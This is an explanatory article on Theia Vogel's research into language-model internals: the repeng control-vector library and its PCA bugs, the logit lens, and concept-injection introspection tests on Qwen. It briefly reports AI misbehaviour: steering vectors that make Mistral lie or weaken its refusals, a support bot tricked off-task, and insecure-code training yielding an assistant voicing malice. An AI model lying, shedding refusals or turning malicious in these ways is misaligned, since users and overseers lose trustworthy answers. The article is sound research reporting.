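# Theia Vogel on control vectors, model introspection and the psychology of language models

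## Theia Vogel's work, and the parts of a language model it deals with

Theia Vogel is an AI researcher, programmer and blogger who studies the internals of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Vogel wrote repeng, an open-source library that changes a model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, and explains such methods, with working code, on the blog vgel.me. Vogel uses the names vgel, @voooooogel and thebes online, and the surname Pearson-Vogel on the paper *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model can notice a change to its own internal state.

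According to the site's home page, Theia Vogel (they/them or she/her) has a background in computational linguistics. Vogel worked full-time at SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for hazardous material, and still advises it part-time. Vogel also worked at Nous Research, which builds open-source and decentralised AI, and did independent research on a grant of computing time from the company Prime Intellect. Vogel now studies personas, the characters that language models speak as, in the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague.

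Many readers found Vogel's work through one post from early 2024, which introduced repeng. The programmer Simon Willison called the post a "delightfully clear explanation" in his link blog on 18th February 2024. A host of the podcast Practical AI had heard a guest mention "activation hacking", looked for an explanation, and discussed Vogel's post in *Episode #258*.

Vogel tends to study language models by building them or examining how they work. For *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, Vogel chose every weight of a tiny language model by hand in an evening, to find out what each part does. In *GPT-3 will ignore tools when it disagrees with them*, Vogel gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a calculator and then faked the calculator's replies. The model accepted a product that was off by one, but when the reply was "1", it ignored the tool and made up a different wrong answer. Vogel advises anyone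 who builds on such models to read the transcripts and the token probabilities, because a right answer does not prove that the model used the tool.

### One prompt, step by step

The handmade model has the same main parts as a commercial one, but it is small enough to follow number by number. Its only task is to continue the pattern "aabaabaab…". For example, if the prompt is "aabaa", the right continuation is "b".

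A program first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works with. In a real model a token is often a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, has 50,257 of them. Vogel's model has two, "a" and "b". Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Vogel used eight numbers. The first five mark the position, the next two mark the token, and the last is scratch space. The final "a" of the prompt starts out as (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), where the first 1 marks the fifth position and the second marks "a".

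The vectors then pass through the model's layers. Researchers call the numbers computed there activations, or hidden states. A layer's attention step lets a position draw on information from earlier positions, using three more vectors per token. The query encodes what a position should look for, the key encodes what it can be found by, and the value encodes what it passes on. Vogel set the queries so that each position attends equally to itself and the one before it. The values are +1 for an "a" and −1 for a "b". At the end of "aabaa", the last two tokens are both "a", so attention returns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, which in this model means "b comes next". If the two tokens had differed, the terms would have cancelled to 0, meaning "a comes next".

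The layer adds this result to the old vector rather than replacing it. If h is the vector that enters a layer and F(h) is what the layer computes, the vector that leaves is h + F(h). The running total for one token position is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In Vogel's model the layer adds 1,024 to the slot for "b", so the stream at the last position becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1024, 0). The 1 in the "a" slot is left over from the input token, and Vogel chose 1,024 to outweigh it. Real models differ mainly in scale. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. Its layers also contain a feed-forward network, a second processing step that Vogel left out.

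After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Here "a" gets 1 and "b" gets 1,024. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. Because the gap is so wide, "b" gets practically all of the probability. A program then picks either the most likely token, as Vogel's code does, or a random one weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

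The probabilities can hold information that the chosen words do not. In the GPT-3 experiments, Vogel inserted 17 as a tool's answer for the tenth Fibonacci number, which is 55. GPT-3 had given "55" a probability of 99.65% at the point where the tool's output was due, but its final answer repeated "17", with a probability of 99.98%. Someone who read only the answer would have concluded that the model did not have the right number.

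### What the model stores, and how to read its middle layers

Vogel's toy model recomputes its whole context for every new token. This is wasteful because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change once computed. Large models therefore store them in a key-value (KV) cache, where later tokens attend to them. If an experimenter alters the activations while the model processes the first part of a conversation, and then stops, the keys and values stored from that part still carry the alteration. The 2026 introspection experiments, part of Vogel's later research, depend on this effect.

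Vogel's other recurring tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Normally a model converts only the final vector of the residual stream into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector after a middle layer, as if the model stopped there. It can work because each layer only adds to the stream, so the vectors tend to keep the same format from one layer to the next.

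On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the readings moved towards the final prediction layer by layer, and often came close to it well before the end. Given a sentence from the GPT-3 paper's abstract up to "model with 175", the middle layers favoured "million". Other cases were less gradual. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, and nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain.

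Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) strengthened this warning in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They found that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token frequencies differed from those of the model's real output by about 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

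This happens for two reasons. The lens treats the contribution of all the remaining layers as zero, although they may add something substantial on average, and the format of the vectors drifts with depth. To correct for this, Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which learns a small adjustment for each layer. Vogel's own posts and the 2026 paper use the plain logit lens, so a strange reading they report from an early layer is weak evidence about what the model has computed. Readings from late layers are more reliable, though the bias disappears only at the very end of the network.

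### Base models, assistants and personas

Developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions in two phases, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes in the standard terms. In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in text from books, code, news and web forums. The result is a base model, which will continue any document. It can already act as a rudimentary assistant if the text it receives looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI, because the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. In post-training, developers adjust the model's weights on such dialogues so that its replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful.

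A persona is a character that the model can speak as. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, a base model has to predict what each of them wants and would do, and it learns many such characters from its training text. Marks and colleagues, all at the AI company Anthropic, argue that post-training picks out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that users mostly deal with that character. Part of their evidence is the well-known and surprising finding that training a model to write insecure code can produce an assistant that expresses a wish to harm people. This makes sense if training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it, since someone who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the idea explains.

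The distinction between a model and the character it produces does not depend on that theory. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, an essay on the field Vogel now works in, describes the underlying model as a simulator of personas and says that the relationship between personas and a model's weights is poorly understood so far. The distinction matters for Vogel's experiments because Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model in the 2024 post, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the main one in the 2026 paper, have both been through post-training. When either of them says "I", the assistant persona is speaking, and its statements about itself do not necessarily describe the underlying network. Vogel also writes about the gap between the two in essays and fiction.

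### Where steering came from

Steering means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. By 2016 researchers could already make a generated face smile by moving an image model's internal vector along a "smile" direction. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues found vectors that made a frozen language model produce a chosen sentence, but each vector required its own optimisation run.

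Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that subtraction is enough. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and took the difference. They then multiplied that difference by a strength c and added it to the residual stream while the model processed some other text:

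h′ = h + c (h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two prompts. After "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL normally continued with an insult. With the love vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

Single examples like this are easy to cherry-pick, so measurements are better evidence. With a wedding vector at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. The vector also improved the model's predictions of real sentences about weddings and left its predictions of unrelated sentences about as good as before, so it was not just making a damaged model repeat a word. Turner and colleagues found a smaller effect across a range of single-word topics at a fixed, low strength. Relevance to the topic rose by 5 to 20%, and the method failed for "art". On a test of toxic text with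 the model OPT, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text somewhat less fluent.

The first of this work came out in May 2023. That October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the wider field its name. Most of the group's members were at the Center for AI Safety or at American universities. The group proposed starting from directions in the activations that represent whole concepts, such as honesty or the pursuit of power, rather than trying to explain a network neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. These directions would be used both to read a model and to control it.

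The group found a direction by collecting activations on many pairs of prompts instead of one, taking the difference within each pair, and applying principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They read the concept in a new text by measuring how far the activations point that way, and controlled the model by adding or subtracting the direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Llama 2 chat models averaged 32% accuracy when scored the usual way, by the probability they give each answer. Reading the truthfulness direction out of the same models gave 57 to 61%. Steering for honesty raised accuracy on the benchmark by 18.1 percentage points over the unsteered model.

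Zou and colleagues point out that reading shows only that a direction predicts a concept, which is a correlation. Showing that the direction does something in the model requires an intervention that changes the model's behaviour. They also note that adding one fixed vector has a drawback, because it pushes the same way whatever the input is. Computing a new vector for each input worked considerably better in their tests, but made the model slower to run.

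The literature grew quickly, and by 2025 it had a full survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. Vogel took up the subject within months of the October paper. In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, the post that introduced repeng, Vogel complained that the group had concentrated on safety and left most other questions alone, including how steering compares with writing a better prompt.

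## How control vectors are made and what they do

Vogel published the post on vgel.me in January 2024. It is part tutorial and part experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open chat model from 2023. Vogel calls the steering directions control vectors. A control vector is actually a list of vectors, one for each layer, and repeng can train the list in about a minute.

### From prompt pairs to a vector

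Vogel starts by writing pairs of prompts that differ in one trait. For honesty, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other has "untruthful" in place of "honest". Both end with the same first words of an answer, such as "The Earth". Because the endings match, most of the difference in the model's activations should come from the trait.

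The endings came from a list of about 300 simple facts that Zou and colleagues had released. Vogel cut each fact at many lengths ("The", then "The Earth", and so on), which produced many more pairs than there were facts. Vogel always left off the last few tokens so that the model still had something to predict.

repeng runs the model on every prompt and records the activations at the last token, layer by layer. As in Zou and colleagues' method, it then takes the difference within each pair, here honest minus untruthful, and uses PCA to find one direction per layer. For the honesty vector, recording the activations took 48 seconds and the PCA took 20.

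To steer the model, repeng adds the vector to the residual stream at each chosen layer:

h ← h + c·v

Here h is the model's activation vector at that layer, v is the control vector for the layer, and c is a coefficient the user picks. A positive c pushes the model towards the first prompt of each pair, a negative c pushes it towards the second, and the size of c sets the strength. Vogel's script changed the fifth through seventeenth layers from the end.

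### What the vectors did to Mistral

Vogel tested the honesty vector with a question from Zou and colleagues' paper. The user is late for work after a party, wants to keep the job, and asks what to tell the boss.

| c | Mistral's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | Repeats that a global pandemic has caused a global pandemic |
| 2 | Promises to be honest, apologises and offers to make up the time |
| 0 (no steering) | Apologises and blames "unforeseen circumstances" |
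| −0.3 | Apologises for staying out late at "a social gathering" |
| −1.5 | Claims that the party was a work event |
| −2 | Claims that the sky was green and that a pencil is a secret weapon |

The lie is believable at −1.5 and absurd at −2, so the coefficient clearly affects the answers. However, they don't become steadily more honest as it rises. The answer at −0.3 is more candid than the unsteered one, and the answer at 2 talks about honesty without mentioning the party. At 3 the text breaks down, even though Vogel's settings already penalised repetition. Vogel suspected superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and a hard push along one also affects others. Alternatively, Vogel suggested, Mistral might simply have learned to associate honesty with the pandemic.

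The psychedelic vector in the post's title failed in a similar way. Vogel contrasted "high on psychedelic drugs" with "sober from psychedelic drugs", because "sober" alone would have mixed in alcohol. The PyPI page for *repeng* shows Mistral's pitches for a TV show with this vector at three strengths. At −2.2 the show is about a serious young journalist. At 1 it is a "wild ride" of vibrant colours. At 2.2 the pitch starts well, then turns into broken characters and a long run of the letter "o".

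The lazy vector had a weak effect. When Vogel asked how to reverse a list in Python, lazy Mistral gave one method and hardworking Mistral gave two. Vogel attributed the small difference to the training data, which reused general-purpose endings instead of coding questions. The self-aware vector had an unwanted effect, making Mistral describe itself as a system built to analyse "the complexities of human emotions and behavior". Rewording the prompts didn't help much, since a mention of mindfulness made the model talk like a therapist.

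Vogel also tried vectors for politics, creativity and time. Mistral introduced itself as a "systemic oppression and inequality distributional wealth exploiter" when steered to the political left. When asked for a story about an idol, the unsteered model wrote about a pop group, while the model steered towards creativity wrote about a worshipped figure. When Vogel steered the model towards the distant past and asked for a recent scientific breakthrough, the model reported a new Roman heaven called "Aetorvallum".

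These are all single outputs from one 2023 model, and Vogel did not score them. They show that a vector made in one minute can change a model's answers dramatically, but not how often it does.

### Steering compared with prompting

Vogel could get much the same lie without a vector. When the prompt told Mistral to pretend to be an untruthful person, it gave a family emergency as its excuse. Vogel saw the advantage of steering in the coefficient c, which sets the vector's strength once the paired prompts have fixed its direction. A user can set c to any number, but it is hard to word a prompt for slightly less lying, or much more.

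Vogel also expected steering to be harder for users to circumvent, because the vector acts on every token. The example was based on a car dealership's GPT-4 support bot, which people had tricked into writing Python. Vogel gave Mistral a weak instruction to stick to cars, then asked it for the seventh planet and insisted that the question was car-related. Unsteered Mistral incorrectly answered Saturn. With a car-dealership vector, it described the seventh car in its inventory, a 2018 Ford. The steered model kept to cars, but it invented one instead of declining to answer, and one question is weak evidence for Vogel's conclusion that escaping a control vector is "at best, incredibly difficult". Zou and colleagues had found that steering can also weaken a model's refusals, and Vogel confirmed this.

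*Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) compared steering vectors with prompting on the same version of Mistral. Another language model, DeepSeek R1, generated 150 prompts that invite stereotypes, and a third, GPT-4o, rated Mistral's answers from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10. On race, the average rating was 7.1 without any intervention, 5.0 with an added instruction to give a fair and unbiased answer, and 2.2 with a steering vector. On gender, the vector did only slightly better than the instruction, at 4.3 against 4.5. The instruction was a single generic sentence, though, and a more careful one might have done better. The ratings also don't measure whether the answers were useful. In the paper's printed example, the steered model lectures the user about stereotypes and never writes the requested story.

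*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* counted 18 comparisons in the literature in which steering controlled the model better than prompting and 7 in which it did worse. Most of these came from papers that proposed a steering method, so the count probably overstates steering's advantage. In AxBench, a benchmark that tested several methods side by side, prompting did better for concrete topics. In all four papers that combined steering with another method, such as prompting, the combination beat either one alone.

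*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) offers a reason why steering can fall short. Prompting also changes a model's activations, but by different amounts at different tokens, while ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. When the researchers varied the steering strength from token to token, steering improved on existing methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench and on personas. Prompting remained better on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. Vogel presented applying the vector uniformly as a strength, but it also seems to be a limitation.

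### What a vector represents

Vogel ends the post by asking why the honesty vector changed Mistral's assessment of another person, when the training prompts had only told the model to act honest or untruthful itself. Asked whether a person who wants to know how to avoid prison has honest intentions, unsteered Mistral expressed doubt. Adding the vector made it describe the person as honest, and subtracting the vector made it describe the person as dishonest.

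The vector may just make words about honesty more or less likely, whoever they describe. That fits this case, where the answer depends on the word "honest", but it doesn't explain the lie about a work event, which contains no such word. Or the direction may represent honesty in general, and the rest of the prompt determines whose honesty it applies to. Vogel left the question open.

von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, ran into a similar mismatch when they steered Mistral-7B and Llama 2. They built a vector for "appropriateness" from labelled examples in which an assistant either did or did not answer harmless requests and refuse toxic ones. Steering with it should have made the models better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Instead, it made them comply more often, or less often, with requests of both kinds.

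They also found that the directions that best detected a concept were often not the best for steering, with truthfulness as the clear exception. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that adding a direction that correctly detects a concept can systematically suppress that concept. A vector's name is therefore only a guess about its effect until someone measures the outputs.

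### When PCA misses the concept

Training can also produce a faulty vector. In 2026 the blogger bamdad reported two faults in how the library uses PCA, in *Two bugs in repeng*. The more serious one is in repeng's default training method, "pca_diff", which applies PCA to the differences between paired activations.

Before PCA looks for the direction of greatest variation, it subtracts the mean from the data. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences and d̄ is their mean, it finds the unit vector w that maximises

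Σ (w · (dᵢ − d̄))²

The trouble is that the mean difference is often the best estimate of the concept, and this step removes it.

Suppose, for example, that the activations have only two dimensions and three prompt pairs give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). All three share the component (2, 0), which is their mean and points in the concept's direction. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). These vary only along the second axis, so PCA returns (0, 1), which is at right angles to the concept's direction.

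repeng's other main option, "pca_center", avoids this. It centres each pair on its own midpoint, so a pair with difference d becomes the two points d/2 and −d/2. In the toy case, these are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5), and (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their mean is already zero, so PCA has nothing to subtract. The squares add up to 6 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and PCA returns (1, 0), the direction that the differences share.

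bamdad limits the complaint to one kind of dataset, in which the positive prompt never changes. An example is "Tell me about oceans" paired with the same request about a list of other things. Since the positive activations are constant, the differences vary only because the other prompts do. In bamdad's test the vector from pca_diff matched the main direction of variation among those other prompts exactly, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer. The vectors from two halves of the data agreed poorly, with a similarity of about 0.1 to 0.4. With a plain average of the differences, the figure was about 0.98.

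In Vogel's own examples, by contrast, both prompts change with each ending. The trait may then show up strongly after some endings and weakly after others, and that variation remains after the subtraction. If the toy differences were (1, 0), (3, 0), (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), PCA would correctly return (1, 0). This variation is probably why the default method worked for the honesty vector.

The second fault is that repeng uses a randomised version of PCA without fixing the random seed, so the same data can give a different vector each time. The change is too small to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. bamdad submitted a one-line fix. IBM also fixed a PCA centring bug in its *Activation Steering* library in July 2025, and made a pairwise form of PCA the default the month after.

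Other research also favours the plain average. According to the 2025 survey, this method performed best in six of the seven papers that compared ways of finding a direction, while PCA tended to do worse. Von Rütte and colleagues scored each method by how much it changed the model's behaviour relative to the loss of fluency. On the instruct version of Mistral-7B, the plain average scored 0.253 across all concepts, a trained classifier 0.186 and PCA 0.127. But their test was somewhat unfair to PCA, because they paired examples at random and left out the careful prompting it usually depends on.

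### How reliably steering works

Measurements support some of what Vogel showed with single examples. With their best settings, von Rütte and colleagues could move Mistral-7B's rate of truthful answers between 22% and 78%. Creativity was harder to steer, and the best range on any model was 24% to 53%. They had to search through layers and strengths separately for each concept, and no one setting worked for every concept or model. Like Vogel, they got gibberish when they steered too strongly.

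In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025), Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich applied control vectors to reasoning rather than to a personality trait. They recorded a model's activations on problems it solved correctly, and contrasted these with its activations on problems it failed or on strings of random characters. Adding the resulting vector to the middle layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct raised its accuracy on simple deduction puzzles and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one example, a robe needs two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The unsteered model gave the total as 2.5 bolts, while the steered model gave the correct answer, 3.

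A vector from the deduction puzzles helped with the maths almost as much as one from the maths problems themselves. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures part of how the model processes reasoning tasks in general. But a contrast with random characters could equally pick out something much broader, such as the difference between sensible text and noise. Accuracy on GSM8K also fluctuated as the strength changed, so some of the gain at the best setting may be luck. Accuracy improved with a negative coefficient, but the sign is arbitrary because PCA finds a line without determining which end is positive.

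They also measured how far steering moved the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values. On the deduction puzzles, this shift grew with the square of the coefficient, so doubling the coefficient roughly quadrupled the shift. If Vogel's vectors behave similarly, that could explain why the text can be fine at 2 and broken at 3. Coefficients from different studies are not comparable, however, because researchers scale their vectors differently.

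The 2025 survey lists several situations where steering is less reliable. Vectors often lose some of their effect when the system prompt differs from the one in the training data. Steering for several concepts at once weakens each of them and damages the model's general abilities more. There is also little evidence that steering works over long texts or conversations, and Vogel's examples, which stop after at most 128 new tokens, don't test this.

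Newer work has not solved these problems. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes steering as "not uniformly reliable" because its effect varies with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer. It looks for ways to predict from the training activations whether a vector will work, for example by how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate.

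How well a vector works also depends on which tokens it is built from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors built from different activations in three chat models. Vectors from the last token of the prompt alone worked best on average, and vectors from the answer alone were among the worst, even though the behaviour appears in the answer. Vogel's method uses the last token of a half-finished answer that follows a prompt, which falls somewhere between the two.

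### repeng since 2024

Vogel released the first version of repeng on 21st January 2024 and version 0.4.0 that December, according to piwheels' *repeng*. As of November 2026, 0.4.0 was still the latest version on PyPI, so the packaged library predates bamdad's report. Repeng's changelog, which Safety CLI's *Repeng* reproduces, describes pca_center as "a more accurate method" but keeps pca_diff as the default. Anyone who installs repeng and follows the original post will therefore get the older method, pca_diff, unless they select pca_center.

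Several updates followed up on the post. Version 0.2.0 let users add and subtract whole control vectors, and it added to the notebooks the coding questions that the lazy vector had lacked. Version 0.4.0 added support for sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features. Vogel had suggested in the post that such cleaner features might stop the "global pandemic" repetitions and allow stronger steering.

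Users can also export a vector to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Vogel received a $5,000 grant to build steering into llama.cpp. The main limit Vogel states is that repeng cannot train vectors for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Many of the largest open models now have this design. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so users can't steer a commercial chatbot this way.

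In the funding proposal *fund thebes model tinkering*, Vogel, writing as thebes, reports that the post has had 65,000 clicks and that researchers have used repeng in their own studies. EasySteer, a project that adds steering to the model-serving program vLLM, reuses some of repeng's code. Siddique and colleagues name repeng as one of two Python libraries for building steering vectors and point out that neither includes tools for scoring. Vogel later used repeng for the 2026 introspection paper, where the vectors represented concepts for the model to notice.

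## Testing whether a model notices an injected concept

A chatbot will readily describe its own thoughts, but its training text is full of people describing theirs, so it may only be imitating them. Researchers can check this with concept injection, in which they steer a model towards a concept, such as bread, and ask whether it notices anything. They know what a correct answer would be because they chose the concept.

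Anthropic first published the method in October 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have worked out the concept from its own words. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

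Lindsey counts a model's report of an internal state as introspection only if the report is accurate, the state causes it, and that influence does not pass through the model's own output. The model must also represent the state as a state ("a thought about love"), and not just have a tendency to say "love". Lindsey had only indirect evidence for the last condition, and much of the later dispute is about it.

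### Vogel's experiment on an open model

Since outsiders can't steer Claude, Vogel tried the idea in December 2025 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which anyone can download. Vogel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, used this procedure:

1. Train a control vector with repeng, by contrasting "Please talk about cat" with "Please talk about anything".
2. Add the vector at layers 21 to 42 (of 64) while the model processes a first user message, which explains the experiment, and a fixed reply of "{ }". The KV cache for this part now carries the alteration.
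3. Remove the vector.
4. Add a second user message that asks whether the model detects an injected thought, and start the reply with "The answer is".
5. Read the probability that the next token is "yes", and compare it with a run without the injection.

The text is the same in both runs, so the model can't infer the injection from anything it reads. The steering is also off by the time the model answers, whereas Lindsey kept it on.

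When Vogel let the model reply, it denied any injection. The injection did shift the model's output probabilities slightly, so Vogel looked for a prompt that would strengthen the effect. The most successful prompt added an explanation of how a transformer can access its earlier states through the KV cache, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

| Injected concept | Text added to the first message | P("yes") without injection | P("yes") with injection | Shift in log-odds |
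|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | None | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| Cat | Explanation | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Cat | Explanation, but wrong about where the injection is | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Cat | Filler (lorem ipsum) of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |
| Bread | None | 0.15% | 0.19% | 0.3 |
| Bread | Explanation | 0.76% | 20.2% | 3.5 |

Vogel concluded from the filler row that the explanation does not work merely by making the prompt longer. The last column, calculated from Vogel's percentages, uses log-odds to measure how strongly the injection pushes the model towards "yes", whatever the starting probability. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of P("yes") divided by P("no"), which equals the gap between the two logits. By this measure, the filler did as well as the explanation. The extra length may therefore supply most of the push, by giving the injection more tokens to act on, while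 the explanation raises the starting probability. The wrong-location result is harder to explain by length, because that prompt was about as long but the push was less than half as strong.

To explain why a small shift matters, Vogel imagines the model as an "ecosystem of circuits" that share one set of weights. Some circuits make any claim of introspection less likely, and others make it more likely. If "yes" becomes more likely only after an injection, some circuits must be responding to the injection itself, even if others outweigh them. Vogel offers this as a way of thinking about the result and did not identify any of the circuits.

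Vogel also tried injecting emergent misalignment, the malice that training on insecure code can produce. With the explanation, P("yes") rose from 0.76% to 5.3% when Vogel used a vector, and to 6.0% when a misaligned version of the model filled the cache. Vogel counted this as detection in the post, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues no longer do because of the results of their larger test. There, these injections shifted answers to ambiguous control questions by 16.6 and 11.9 percentage points on average, and answers to the introspection questions by only 2.0 and 0.8.

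### Nine concepts and 24 prompts

The 2026 paper *Latent Introspection* repeats the experiment on the same model at a larger scale. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music) and trained each concept's vector with ten random seeds. They also combined four descriptions of the injection with six backgrounds to make 24 prompts. One description was correct, one was incorrect (that the researcher had fine-tuned the weights), one was vague and one was poetic. The background was the explanation, filler, a poetic text, a cheerful text on gardening, a history of introspection in human psychology, or nothing.

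With the correct description but no background explanation, injection raised the average P("yes") from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the explanation, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The explanation made detection far more likely and increased false positives by only 0.6 percentage points.

The paper's accuracy score averages the probability of a correct answer with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%. The correct description scored about 70% with the explanation (the average of 39.9% and 99.2%) and 50.1% without it. Surprisingly, the vague description with meaningless filler scored highest, at 84%. But the question in the vague prompt is whether some concept seems "particularly salient", and lingering traces of the concept could be enough to produce a "yes". The incorrect description worked about as well as the correct one, which suggests that the model can't distinguish steering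 from fine-tuning.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then tested whether the model could tell which concept they had injected. They gave it a numbered list in shuffled order, and used the logit lens to read the probability of each number at layer 62. They measured the result as mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how much the answers vary overall, and the second measures how much they still vary once the injected concept is known. If the answers don't depend on the injection, the two terms are equal and I is 0. If the model always picks the right one of nine equally likely concepts, I is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

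With the correct description, the explanation raised mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The poetic description with the history of psychology gave the highest figure, 1.66 bits, which is roughly enough to narrow nine candidates down to three. In that condition, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but it never identified cats or bread, the two concepts in Vogel's original post. Some of the successes also reflect a habit of guessing. With the correct description and the explanation, the model picked programming 99.7% of the time when that was the correct answer, but it also picked programming in 43% of all cases.

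The detection rates may be lower for concepts other than the nine tested. In a March 2026 summary of the paper, Vogel, Vaněk and colleagues say they picked those nine partly because the model detected them well.

The logit lens also showed a signal that mostly disappears before the output. Although the injection ends at layer 42, P("yes") starts to rise only around layer 48. The gap in P("yes") between runs with and without an injection peaks around layers 58 to 62, then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. P("yes") approaches 100% at the peak after an injection, but Vogel had found that it also rises somewhat there without one, so the evidence is the gap rather than the height of the peak.

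Two larger models responded very differently to the prompts. With the correct description, the explanation lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy with the explanation, but its accuracy was about as high with other texts. The signal faded in the final layers of both models.

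### Noise, or a general push towards "yes"

Injection might simply make a model less certain of its answers, including a confident "no". *Introspection or entropy?* tests this on 14 open models. Injection tended to make confident answers less certain, whether they were "yes" or "no". In several models, it made "yes" less likely for questions like "Is the Earth round?" On average, it shifted answers about injected thoughts no more than answers to factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions. The models were also about as likely to say "yes" when asked about a concept that hadn't been injected as about the one that had.

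The same post points out that a shift can be hard to see in probabilities. The push in log-odds that takes "yes" from 50% to 95% takes it from 0.001% to only 0.02%. This matters for Vogel's control questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The cat injection raised the average P("yes") on these from 0.001% to 0.005%. Vogel treated this as no shift, but it is about 1.6 in log-odds, or anywhere from 1 to 2.5 given the rounding. That is well below the 5.0 for the introspection question with the explanation but similar to the 1.3 without it, so Vogel's first hint of detection could have been noise.

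The later results are harder to dismiss. *Introspection or entropy?* kept the steering on while the model answered, which probably adds noise that Vogel's procedure avoids. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same size. Across 16 of the prompts, the random vectors raised P("yes") by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors, so a large disturbance alone does not produce the effect.

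The results on the control questions are less clear. With the correct description, injection shifted responses to questions with obvious answers by less than 0.2 points. But it shifted responses to questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions this shift was larger than the one on the introspection question. The largest shift on the introspection question was greater, at 39.1 points, but some of the effect may come from injection making "yes" more likely wherever the model is unsure.

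A critic also suspected that Vogel had cherry-picked the layers. Vogel replied that they were the middle third of the model, chosen before the experiments. When Vogel later searched all ranges, layers 18 to 33 worked much better, with P("yes") at 89% for cat and 73% for bread, and the answers to the control questions did not change. Vogel kept the original range for the main results because, at the new layers, the cat vector no longer made the model talk about cats.

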